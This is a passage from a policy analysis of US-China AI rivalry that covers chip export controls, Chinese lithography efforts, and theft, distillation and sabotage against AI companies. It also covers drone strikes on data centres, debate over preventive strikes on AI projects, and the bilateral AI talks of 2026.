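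China has also spent heavily on making chips. The third round of its national chip fund has $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Spending on equipment for Chinese chip factories reached a record $49.5 billion in 2024. Goldman Sachs expects it to be about $44 billion in 2026 and $61 billion in 2028, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Chinese suppliers' share of the factories' equipment purchases rose from about 10 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025. Since the end of 2025, the government has required factories adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

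Chinese factories also bought foreign tools while they could. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that they aggressively acquired advanced DUV machines, which the rules barred only certain companies from buying. China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales in 2024 but only 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

Lithography remains the weakest part of the Chinese effort. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making advanced DUV machines, which only foreign companies had previously produced in quantity. The company plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML installs roughly 130 in a typical year. The first machines are for testing rather than volume production, and delays in getting Japanese components have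 slowed output. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that another Shanghai toolmaker, SMEE, says more than 90 percent of the key components in its chipmaking systems are Chinese, but that may be true only of simpler machines.

A month before the news from Shanghai, the AI Futures Project forecast that China would not make these machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the news as an embarrassment for that forecast, but five untested machines are not commercial production. The bank UBS, however, now expects high volumes within two to five years.

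The EUV effort is further behind. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* carries a Reuters report on a secret laboratory in Shenzhen that finished a prototype in early 2025 with help from former ASML engineers. The machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. UBS doubts China will have EUV tools within a decade.

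China has retaliated most effectively by restricting mineral exports. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets, motors and weapons, and produces nearly all of its gallium, which goes into some chips. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands announced limits on DUV exports, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. In December 2024, a day after the American memory controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. It issued its first licensing rules for rare earths in April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs. It announced much broader rules in October 2025, after Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. When Trump and Xi met that month, each side agreed to suspend its new rules for a year.

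Beijing has also discouraged purchases of American chips. In 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the memory maker Micron. In 2025, soon after the United States let H20 sales resume, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and pressed companies not to buy the chip. But developers still prefer Nvidia's products for training, partly because its software is much more mature, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

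### Which responses the controls caused

Some of these efforts are much older than the chip controls. China created its national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan the next year. The EUV project began around 2019, six years before Reuters reported on it in late 2025. The 2022 controls can't have caused it, but earlier American pressure on the Netherlands may have. China has also won about 30 percent of the world market for older, simpler chips, according to the Rhodium Group, a research firm cited by DW. The controls mostly don't cover those chips, so China was expanding even where it faced few restrictions.

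The controls clearly caused the smuggling, since the goods would otherwise have been legal to buy. They probably caused the 2023 and 2024 mineral restrictions too, because the timing fits closely. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy Chinese tools, which years of official encouragement had not done. The memory maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted the company in 2022, and it is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools.

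Comparing China before and after October 2022 cannot show how much of the rest the controls caused. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, and China's demand for AI chips would have risen sharply with or without controls. The United States also imposed the controls partly because China was already advancing, and Chinese companies stockpiled chips and tools ahead of new rules. For example, if Chinese suppliers' share of equipment purchases would have reached 30 percent by 2025 without the controls, the controls account for 5 points of the 25-point rise, but they account for 20 points if the share would have reached only 15 percent.

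### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The controls have almost certainly left Chinese developers with fewer and worse chips than they wanted. The Center for a New American Security, an American policy institute, reaches that conclusion in *Sharper* (2026), and so does CEIAS, which puts Chinese production of AI processors three to five years behind TSMC's. Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

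It is harder to say how much this has slowed Chinese AI models. Egan reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. At that rate, with algorithmic progress alone, a developer with a ninth of the leader's computing power, roughly China's position, would need about 25 months to match one of the leader's models, or less if it kept adding chips. The actual lag is about seven months, so Chinese developers make up much of the deficit in other ways, such as concentrating their chips on a few models, renting chips abroad and copying American models.

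The lag has not clearly grown either. In 2025 Egan expected tighter controls to widen it, but this year's estimates are only slightly above the average since 2023 and well within the usual range. The controls may have prevented China from catching up, or a fast follower might have lagged about this much without them.

People usually cite DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that scarcity made Chinese companies efficient. R1 came out a little over four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well. Egan thinks R1's efficiency is consistent with the existing trend, since following a known approach takes fewer resources than finding one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, thinks Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency and adoption because of both industry constraints and government policy. The controls probably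 strengthened a preference for efficiency that already existed.

Chip export controls explain the popularity of open-weight models less well. Releasing a model lets customers run it on their own chips, which helps a company that is short of computing power. But it also attracts foreign customers who would not send their data to China. And the American company Meta released open-weight models though it had no shortage of chips.

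### Buying time or keeping China down

Supporters see the controls as a way to gain time for safety. If a leader can slow down only by the length of its lead, as Amodei argues, every month the controls add to that lead is a month that American developers could spend on making AI safer. The controls also limit computing power that the Chinese armed forces might use, without threatening anyone with violence. This argument holds even if some chips are smuggled, because smuggled chips cost more and come with less support. But the extra time improves safety only if American companies use it for that, and the controls don't require them to.

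Many people in the American technology industry object to the controls for commercial reasons. Nvidia has called them "misguided", and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less reason to develop its own. On this view, the controls backfire by encouraging China to build a competing chip industry. This argument is only partly convincing, because Beijing wanted its own industry long before 2022 and has discouraged purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them.

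Chinese leaders see the controls as part of an effort to hold their country back. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given him some grounds for this shortly before the 2022 controls, when he said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. According to Transformer, the Biden administration adopted its policy partly because it feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance.

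Trump's government uses even more provocative language. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced the November rule as covering "Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology". Trump's 2025 AI plan began by declaring a race for "global dominance", and a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests how denying China technology and talking of dominance might weaken the Chinese officials and scientists most likely to support restraint.

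Export controls meant to buy time would look much the same to Beijing as controls meant to suppress China permanently. Washington could make the difference clear by stating what China would have to do for the controls to end, such as accepting verified limits on dangerous AI, but the published rules contain no such offer.

### How closely the controls resemble the 1941 embargo

The oil embargo met five conditions that together made war attractive to Japan. The chip controls meet them only in part:

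| Condition | Japan's oil in 1941 | China's AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The good was vital | Ships and aircraft could not move without it | Leading AI needs the best chips, but most of the economy and armed forces do not |
| There was no substitute | Synthetic fuel was far too scarce | Chinese chips work, but the best are nearer to Nvidia's products of five years ago |
| The deadline was visible | Stocks would run out within about two years | None so far |
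| Another supply was within reach | Japan could seize the Dutch oilfields | China can smuggle and rent chips, but would struggle to use captured factories |
| Neither side would accept the other's terms | Washington wanted Japan out of China | Washington has set no terms for lifting the controls, though it has bargained over sales |

The biggest difference is that China faces no deadline for acting. Unlike a navy's oil, a data centre's chips are not used up when it runs. They wear out slowly and fall behind newer ones, so waiting worsens China's relative position but never takes away its ability to act. Chinese leaders can also expect domestic production to improve.

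Two developments could put China under time pressure. First, the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban the servicing of DUV machines already installed at five leading Chinese chipmakers and press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. China makes all its advanced chips with these machines, so output could start to fall as they broke down. Chinese factories have been preparing by using outside engineers and unofficial spare parts. Second, Chinese leaders might come to believe that AI was about to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. If China were still short of chips at that point, the shortage would matter far more to them than a commercial handicap.

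China still gets some chips through smuggling and some computing power through foreign data centres. This makes the controls less effective but also less dangerous, because China has access it could lose. Roosevelt meant to leave Japan in a similar position by still allowing it some oil. The US did not plan to leave China this access, and the November rule is meant to close both routes.

China also has leverage that Japan lacked. It can respond to chip controls by restricting mineral exports, then trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, as it did in October 2025. Japan had nothing the United States needed as badly, so it could only give in, endure the embargo or fight. China's behaviour so far fits the idea that denial leads to war only when several conditions coincide, but this is a weak test of the idea because so many of those conditions are missing at once.

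### What the controls do to incentives over Taiwan

Some critics worry that the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. If China depends on TSMC's factories as much as the United States does, a war that destroyed them would hurt both. The controls cut China off from the most advanced chips made there, so China would have less to lose from such a war. Suppose the United States adds 90 units of computing power a year and China adds 10, and that losing Taiwan's factories would cut these to 10 and 5. China would add half as much computing power each year, but the American advantage would shrink from ninefold to twofold. A government that feared a decisive American lead might find that attractive.

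The controls may also make war less likely. Capturing the factories would gain China little, because they would stop working without foreign machines, parts and engineers. China still imports hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, as well as Japanese components for its new lithography machines, and a war would put these supplies at risk when it needs them most. Weaker chips may also make China's armed forces less confident of winning. If its leaders expect to make advanced chips at home by the 2030s, they have a reason to wait.

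That last reason would no longer apply once China succeeded, because it would not need foreign chips and would have less to lose from a war. The controls could therefore reduce the risk of war over the next few years but raise it in the following decade. They would also raise the risk in the next few years if Chinese leaders expected American AI to become decisive before their own factories were ready. But China's claim to Taiwan goes back to 1949 or earlier, long before anyone made advanced chips there, so the controls are more likely to affect when its leaders consider force than whether they want Taiwan. Those leaders would also weigh many other things before starting a war.

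## Theft, sabotage and attacks on AI infrastructure

If Chinese leaders came to expect American AI to become decisive before their own chip factories were ready, they would have quicker options than building factories. They could steal the American models, sabotage the companies' work or attack the data centres. Thieves, hackers and one government have already done some of these things to AI companies or their suppliers, though not always for the reasons the causal chain assumes:

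| Date | Target | Who did it | What happened | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer | Copied files about AI chips and data centres | Strong: a jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | An unknown hacker | Read an internal staff forum | None |
| 2024 | OpenAI employees | A hacking group, probably Chinese | Sent deceptive emails | Moderate: OpenAI's own investigation |
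| 2024 | ByteDance | An intern | Interfered with the training of a model | Fairly strong: ByteDance dismissed and sued the intern |
| Up to February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Questioned Claude on a huge scale to train their own models | Moderate: Anthropic's own data |
| March 2026 | Amazon data centres in the Gulf | Iran | Drone strikes | Strong: Iran confirmed it |
| 2026 | Anthropic | A contractor's employee | Got into the restricted Mythos model | Moderate: press reports |
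| September 2026 | OpenAI | Security researchers | Reached internal systems | Fairly strong: press reports of the researchers' work |

### Theft and copying

The case against Ding is the best established. He copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

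According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed it, but apparently did not get algorithms or training data. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public. Nobody has publicly linked the hacker to a government.

Harris and Harris (2025) claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, but outsiders cannot check what most of these people said. The public cases they list include Ding's theft, the emails to OpenAI's staff, and a stolen key that gave Chinese state hackers access to data on Microsoft's cloud servers.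 These cases show that China spies on American technology companies, but none involves the weights of a leading model.

A developer can copy a rival's model without breaking in, by asking it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on technical clues such as internet addresses. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it wants tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

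These figures are also indirect evidence that the companies do not have Claude's weights, since a company that had them would hardly need to ask Claude 13 million questions. If Chinese spies have stolen the weights of leading American models, they do not seem to have passed them on to these companies.

Distillation does not explain all of China's progress either. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan listed several advances that Chinese companies had made themselves. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the computing and memory a model needs to relate the parts of a text to each other, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, adopted it. Moonshot AI developed a design that can handle texts of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). Perfect security at American companies would therefore slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

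Theft is probably getting easier because attackers now have AI too. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers used an Anthropic model to combine two security flaws and reach OpenAI's internal systems in under three days. Copying a model's weights would be harder, because they are very large files that companies guard more closely. But a government's hackers would have more people and money, and could take months.

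Suppliers may also be a weak point. Tom's Hardware reports that an employee of an Anthropic contractor allegedly used legitimate access to the company's services to get into Mythos, its restricted bug-finding model. Such access lets someone use the model but does not give them a copy of it.

### Whether easy theft makes a bid safer

Harris and Harris argue that weak security at American AI companies gives China the benefit of an American lead. They write that until the companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". In the scenario that worries them, an American company comes close to superintelligence and Chinese spies copy what they need. China then covertly sabotages the American company, and Chinese companies finish the work first.

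Theft also weakens the main safety argument for a lead. If a rival could copy each new model a month after the leader finished it, the leader could spare about one month for caution instead of seven.

On the other hand, a rival has less to fear from a monopoly if it can steal the technology, so better security can make an attack more likely. The rival in the earlier bargaining example attacks if it sees more than a 26 percent chance of a decisive shift in power. Suppose it sees a 40 percent chance of an American breakthrough and a 50 percent chance of stealing the result in time. Its chance of falling decisively behind is then 20 percent, so it waits. If better American security cut its chance of a successful theft from 50 to 20 percent, its chance of falling behind would rise to 32 percent and it would attack.

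The example assumes that the thief would only want to catch up. A rival that already had a copy of the best model might gain even more by disabling the original. Theft could then lead to sabotage instead of replacing it, which is the sequence Harris and Harris fear.

A stolen model also needs chips to run on. China has about a ninth of America's computing power for AI, so it could run roughly a ninth as many copies, and it would have to steal again each time the leader built a better model. A rival can therefore rely on theft more safely when progress is slow. If AI were improving so fast that last month's model was already obsolete, theft would do little to reassure the rival.

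### Sabotage

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged another country's AI project, though skilful sabotage might pass for a software bug. The ByteDance case shows that one person with access can disrupt a model's training. ByteDance said its intern had acted maliciously, and nobody has suggested that a foreign government was involved.

Harris and Harris also worry about hardware. American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, and China could alter many of these for surveillance or sabotage. Moving production to the United States would take years.

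They want the United States to be able to disrupt its rivals' work in return. Their plan would make a national superintelligence project part of an offensive effort that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries". The project would also develop AI-powered "denial capabilities", whose description is blacked out in the published version. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that some American advocates of a national project want it to sabotage Chinese ones. That gives China a reason to prepare sabotage of its own, even if Washington never adopts the plan.

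### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The United States and Israel had just begun bombing Iran, and The Intercept (2026) describes the drone strikes as retaliation.

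The strikes damaged buildings, started fires and cut off power. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that customers lost banking and payment services. Amazon divides its Emirati operations into three zones so that customers can switch to another if one fails, but Iran knocked out two of the three at once. This design protects less well against an attacker, who can target several zones together, than against unrelated accidents. If each zone failed independently on one day in a thousand, two would fail on the same day about once in 900 years.

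Within days of Iran's first drone strikes on its data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, Amazon warned that it expected recovery "to be prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Iran hit the sites several more times. By a later truce, Amazon was reporting on its status page that repairs would take months (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). An attack that stopped the leading AI companies' work for several months could use up most of the American lead. But those companies train their models at many sites and can store copies of the weights elsewhere, so a few drones would not stop their work for that long.

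Data centres are easy targets because their owners protect them against intruders but not against drones and missiles, as Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) points out. Both sides in the war seem to have treated them as legitimate targets. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on April 2, according to an article from Georgia Tech.

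Iran was already at war, like most states that have attacked nuclear programs, so it had less to lose from further retaliation than a country at peace. These cases therefore do not show that China would bomb data centres in Virginia, or that the United States would bomb data centres in China.

The Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons, and both are within easy range of Iranian drones. But China would need long-range missiles or saboteurs to reach data centres in the United States, and American officers watching a missile approach could not tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead. China would be relying on them not to retaliate in the half-hour or less before it landed.

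Moving the most advanced American AI work to data centres abroad could make a limited strike more tempting. A rival might think an attack on an American project in the Gulf was much less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than an attack on American soil. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that choosing where to build the most advanced data centres is becoming a strategic decision, and asks what work should be done in which countries.

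### The CNAS report and the reaction in China

American analysts have begun to discuss openly what the United States should do if China pulls ahead. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines the choices facing the United States and China when neither has it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it and when both do. He does not forecast when AGI will arrive. Nor does he think it would automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost.

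Two of the summary's nine recommendations concern intervention and theft. One is that the United States should run an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The other is that it should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The summary also recommends diplomatic channels with China, and none of its recommendations mentions bombing. The proposed exercise has some precedent. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through a crisis over AGI.

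According to press accounts, the discussion of bombing appears in the body of the report and in remarks Stokes made at an online event in early September. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage about how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes apparently thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the same reasoning would apply to China, which is currently behind. Wilkins also writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, but the report's introduction contradicts this.

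Stokes calls strikes on data centres the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French website Developpez.com (*Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*). The Taiwanese site yam News (2026) reports that he said at the event that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to decide whether extreme measures were necessary. On these accounts, Stokes is recommending that the government study strikes, not that it carry them out.

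Chinese coverage focused on the strikes. The news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) described the proposal as pushing technological competition towards a hot war. The Shanghai outlet Kankan News (看看新闻, 2026) ran a headline in which an AI expert attributed the talk of attacking data centres to American desperation.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, gave the most detailed reply. According to yam News, Hu wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal, and said the aim was to deter an attack, not to start a war.

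None of these commentators speaks for the Chinese government, but Hu's threat illustrates why Fearon expects nuclear weapons to discourage preventive attacks. Hu also argued that Stokes deserved attention partly because of his time in government, which shows how quickly a rival can take an analyst's proposal as a sign of official thinking. The exercise Stokes recommends would help the United States prepare to stop its main rival from ever having AGI, and to Beijing that could look much like preparing to seek an AI monopoly.

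### The link to bids for AI monopoly

Of these responses, rivals have clearly used only theft and copying against leading AI companies. Government sabotage and military strikes on AI projects have so far only been discussed. Iran bombed data centres, but in a war that was not about AI.

The public evidence also does not tie the thefts to a bid for AI monopoly. Ding started copying Google's files in 2022, two years before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and Chinese industrial espionage is much older than that. Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to copy whatever the US government announced, because distilling Claude saves money. Technology denial may have made copying more attractive by leaving them short of chips.

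Governments might respond to a monopoly bid by changing what their spies look for. A company stealing to build a competing product will take chip designs or a model's answers. A government that fears being overpowered will also want to know how close the leader is to a breakthrough and which facilities are essential to the leader's work. Chinese intelligence may already be looking for this information, but that is hard to confirm because governments keep their spies' instructions secret, and a spy who only reads a company's research plans leaves much less evidence than 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

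## How companies and governments have answered bids for AI leadership

Companies' motives are easier to document than governments' because some founders of the leading AI companies explained theirs in emails that are now public. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its non-profit mission, and both sides released messages from its early years. The founders who wrote them believed that one laboratory might come to control AGI, and they started OpenAI in response.

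### OpenAI as an answer to DeepMind

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders wanted to build AGI. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. On the day OpenAI opened that December, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and proposed raising their pay. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

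By 2017 OpenAI's founders were worried about each other. They were planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He reminded Musk that Musk himself had feared Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to give Musk the chance to do the same. Musk left the board in early 2018, soon after predicting that OpenAI would fail against Google unless it joined his car company, Tesla.

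These emails are good evidence of motive because they predate the lawsuit by years. But Altman wanted Musk's money and knew that Musk feared DeepMind, so he had a reason to stress the danger from Google whether or not it worried him most. Each side in the lawsuit also chose which messages to publish. Ambition and scientific curiosity probably mattered too.

The emails are even weaker evidence of DeepMind's intentions. Musk was describing an opponent when he wrote about ruling the world. DeepMind's leaders also spent years trying to win more independence from Google, which suggests that they too were uneasy about one company controlling AGI.

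The emails also cannot show how much OpenAI sped up the race. But it clearly hurried Google, the company its founders had wanted to counterbalance. Google responded to ChatGPT by merging its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis in 2023.

Founders of later laboratories gave similar reasons. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to start Anthropic, according to Transformer. Anthropic has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for the leaders to include developers who care about safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence the next year, promising to protect its work from commercial pressure. Anthropic's founders were more worried about carelessness than about monopoly, but their distrust of the leader also led to another competitor.

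This supports the second, third and fourth links of the causal chain, at least among companies. People believed that a rival could succeed, expected harm if it did, and raced. It provides little evidence about war, because companies cannot use military force against each other and can take their disputes to court.

### How American companies promoted a race with China

In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. OpenAI's founders had similarly used fear of Google to justify starting a new laboratory.

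Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *When the Chips Are Down*, and one of them summarizes it in Transformer. American fears of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that privacy rules on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Companies that sold AI to the armed forces also warned about falling behind China. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI.

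In 2021 a national commission on AI called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on the technology and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who later helped write the MAIM proposal. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". When the White House asked for advice on its AI plan that year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

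Businesses have used the premise that the United States must lead in AI to support opposite policies. Anthropic says the country should restrict chip sales to stay ahead, while Nvidia says the country will win by selling chips widely. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". When people on both sides of a question appeal to the same race, they probably hold their positions for other reasons.

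Chinese companies are competing, even if some people profit from saying so, and their best models are only months behind. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues have a stronger case against the more specific claim that the Chinese government is racing to AGI for a decisive advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls this claim a "dangerous fiction." Like Rendall and colleagues, he warns that it could come true by provoking China to race.

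### Whether China is racing for AGI

China's published plans focus mostly on applying AI. In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI development should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications. The government's AI+ Initiative, issued that August, is its most comprehensive AI strategy, and Transformer reports that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its goals are to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and help with an ageing population. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

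Chinese official references to AGI are hard to interpret in translation. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and need not mean a system that matches humans at most things. The Politburo used it in April 2023 when it called for attention to both AGI's development and its risks. An American reader could take this as an early declaration of a race to AGI, much as a Chinese reader could misunderstand the American government's use of "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.

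Several Chinese companies are more explicit. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Transformer objects that these companies spend a fraction of what Western laboratories do, noting that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Zhipu is a small company. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years, though much of that will serve ordinary cloud customers, and American companies still spend far more.

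Analysts disagree less about the evidence than about where China is heading. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. But Stokes writes in a report for CNAS that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities. Stokes calls China's approach a messy mixture and does not think AGI guides its AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, though that could change.

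Both descriptions can be correct, since a goal can rise in importance and still rank below economic growth. It is harder to tell whether China prefers applications or lacks the means to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so putting all their resources into larger models would make little sense. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which they think will need a body that can act in the physical world.

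If a shortage of chips is the main reason for China's restraint, that restraint could end once China can make enough of its own. If Chinese leaders instead do not expect AGI to decide the balance of power, more chips would not change their aims, but a dramatic American breakthrough might. China could also have a secret program, but one large enough to compete would use so many of the country's scarce chips that Chinese companies would probably notice the shortage.

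### Chinese answers to particular American acts

China has not publicly answered the 2024 recommendation for an American "Manhattan Project" with a project of its own. The AI+ Initiative came nine months after the recommendation and the Five-Year Plan came 16 months after it, so Chinese officials had time to respond in either document, but they responded mildly or not at all. They may have noticed that Congress had not funded the project. This suggests that a call for a bid does not automatically set off a matching one, but it is weak evidence about how China would react to a bid already under way.

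China responded diplomatically to America's declared aim of "global dominance" in AI. Three days after Trump published his AI plan in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Li's government must have prepared the proposal before seeing the American plan, so the plan did not cause it. But American talk of dominance made it easier for China to present itself as the country willing to share.

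Anthropic's Mythos produced a more competitive reaction. In April 2026 the company said the model was too good at finding software flaws for general release, and gave it to selected organizations, mostly American, so that they could repair their systems first. This was a safety measure, but it also left Chinese companies without a tool their competitors had. A Chinese analyst likened Mythos to a Gatling gun, and Zhou Hongyi, who presented a rival tool about two months later, also saw Mythos as a weapon.

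Both men work in cybersecurity, and Zhou had a product to sell, so he had a reason to stress the foreign threat, as Wang did in Washington. Their comments show how part of the Chinese industry reacted, and only suggest what the government thought. Chinese users benefit when Anthropic's partners repair widely used software, but they benefit less if they use Chinese programs that none of those partners checks, and China has been encouraging its organizations to switch to such programs. Restricting a dangerous model can therefore push a rival to build its own, even when the developer is trying to be careful.

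### The talks of 2026

The two governments also began to talk about AI that spring. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they were considering official discussions. Mythos could find flaws in both countries' software, which gave them a common problem, though the timing does not prove that it was the reason for the talks.

| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Result for AI |
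|---|---|---|
| May 13–15 | Trump visits Beijing | The leaders discuss AI and tell their officials to set up a channel for talks |
| September 20 | Officials meet in New York | The United States proposes alerts about serious AI incidents |
| Late September | Xi visits Washington | The leaders agree on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | They agree to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to the Americans |

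Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the May meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from the American specialists' forum DigiChina, was more cautious about the new channels.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, kept chip export controls out of the discussion when he proposed the system in September. This probably made agreement easier, but it also left unaddressed the American policy that China most resents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the Washington summit, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed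 forces.

The two governments used different names for what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The difference is harmless as long as both sides know they mean the same thing, but it would matter if an American official used the channel to report an incident involving superintelligence.

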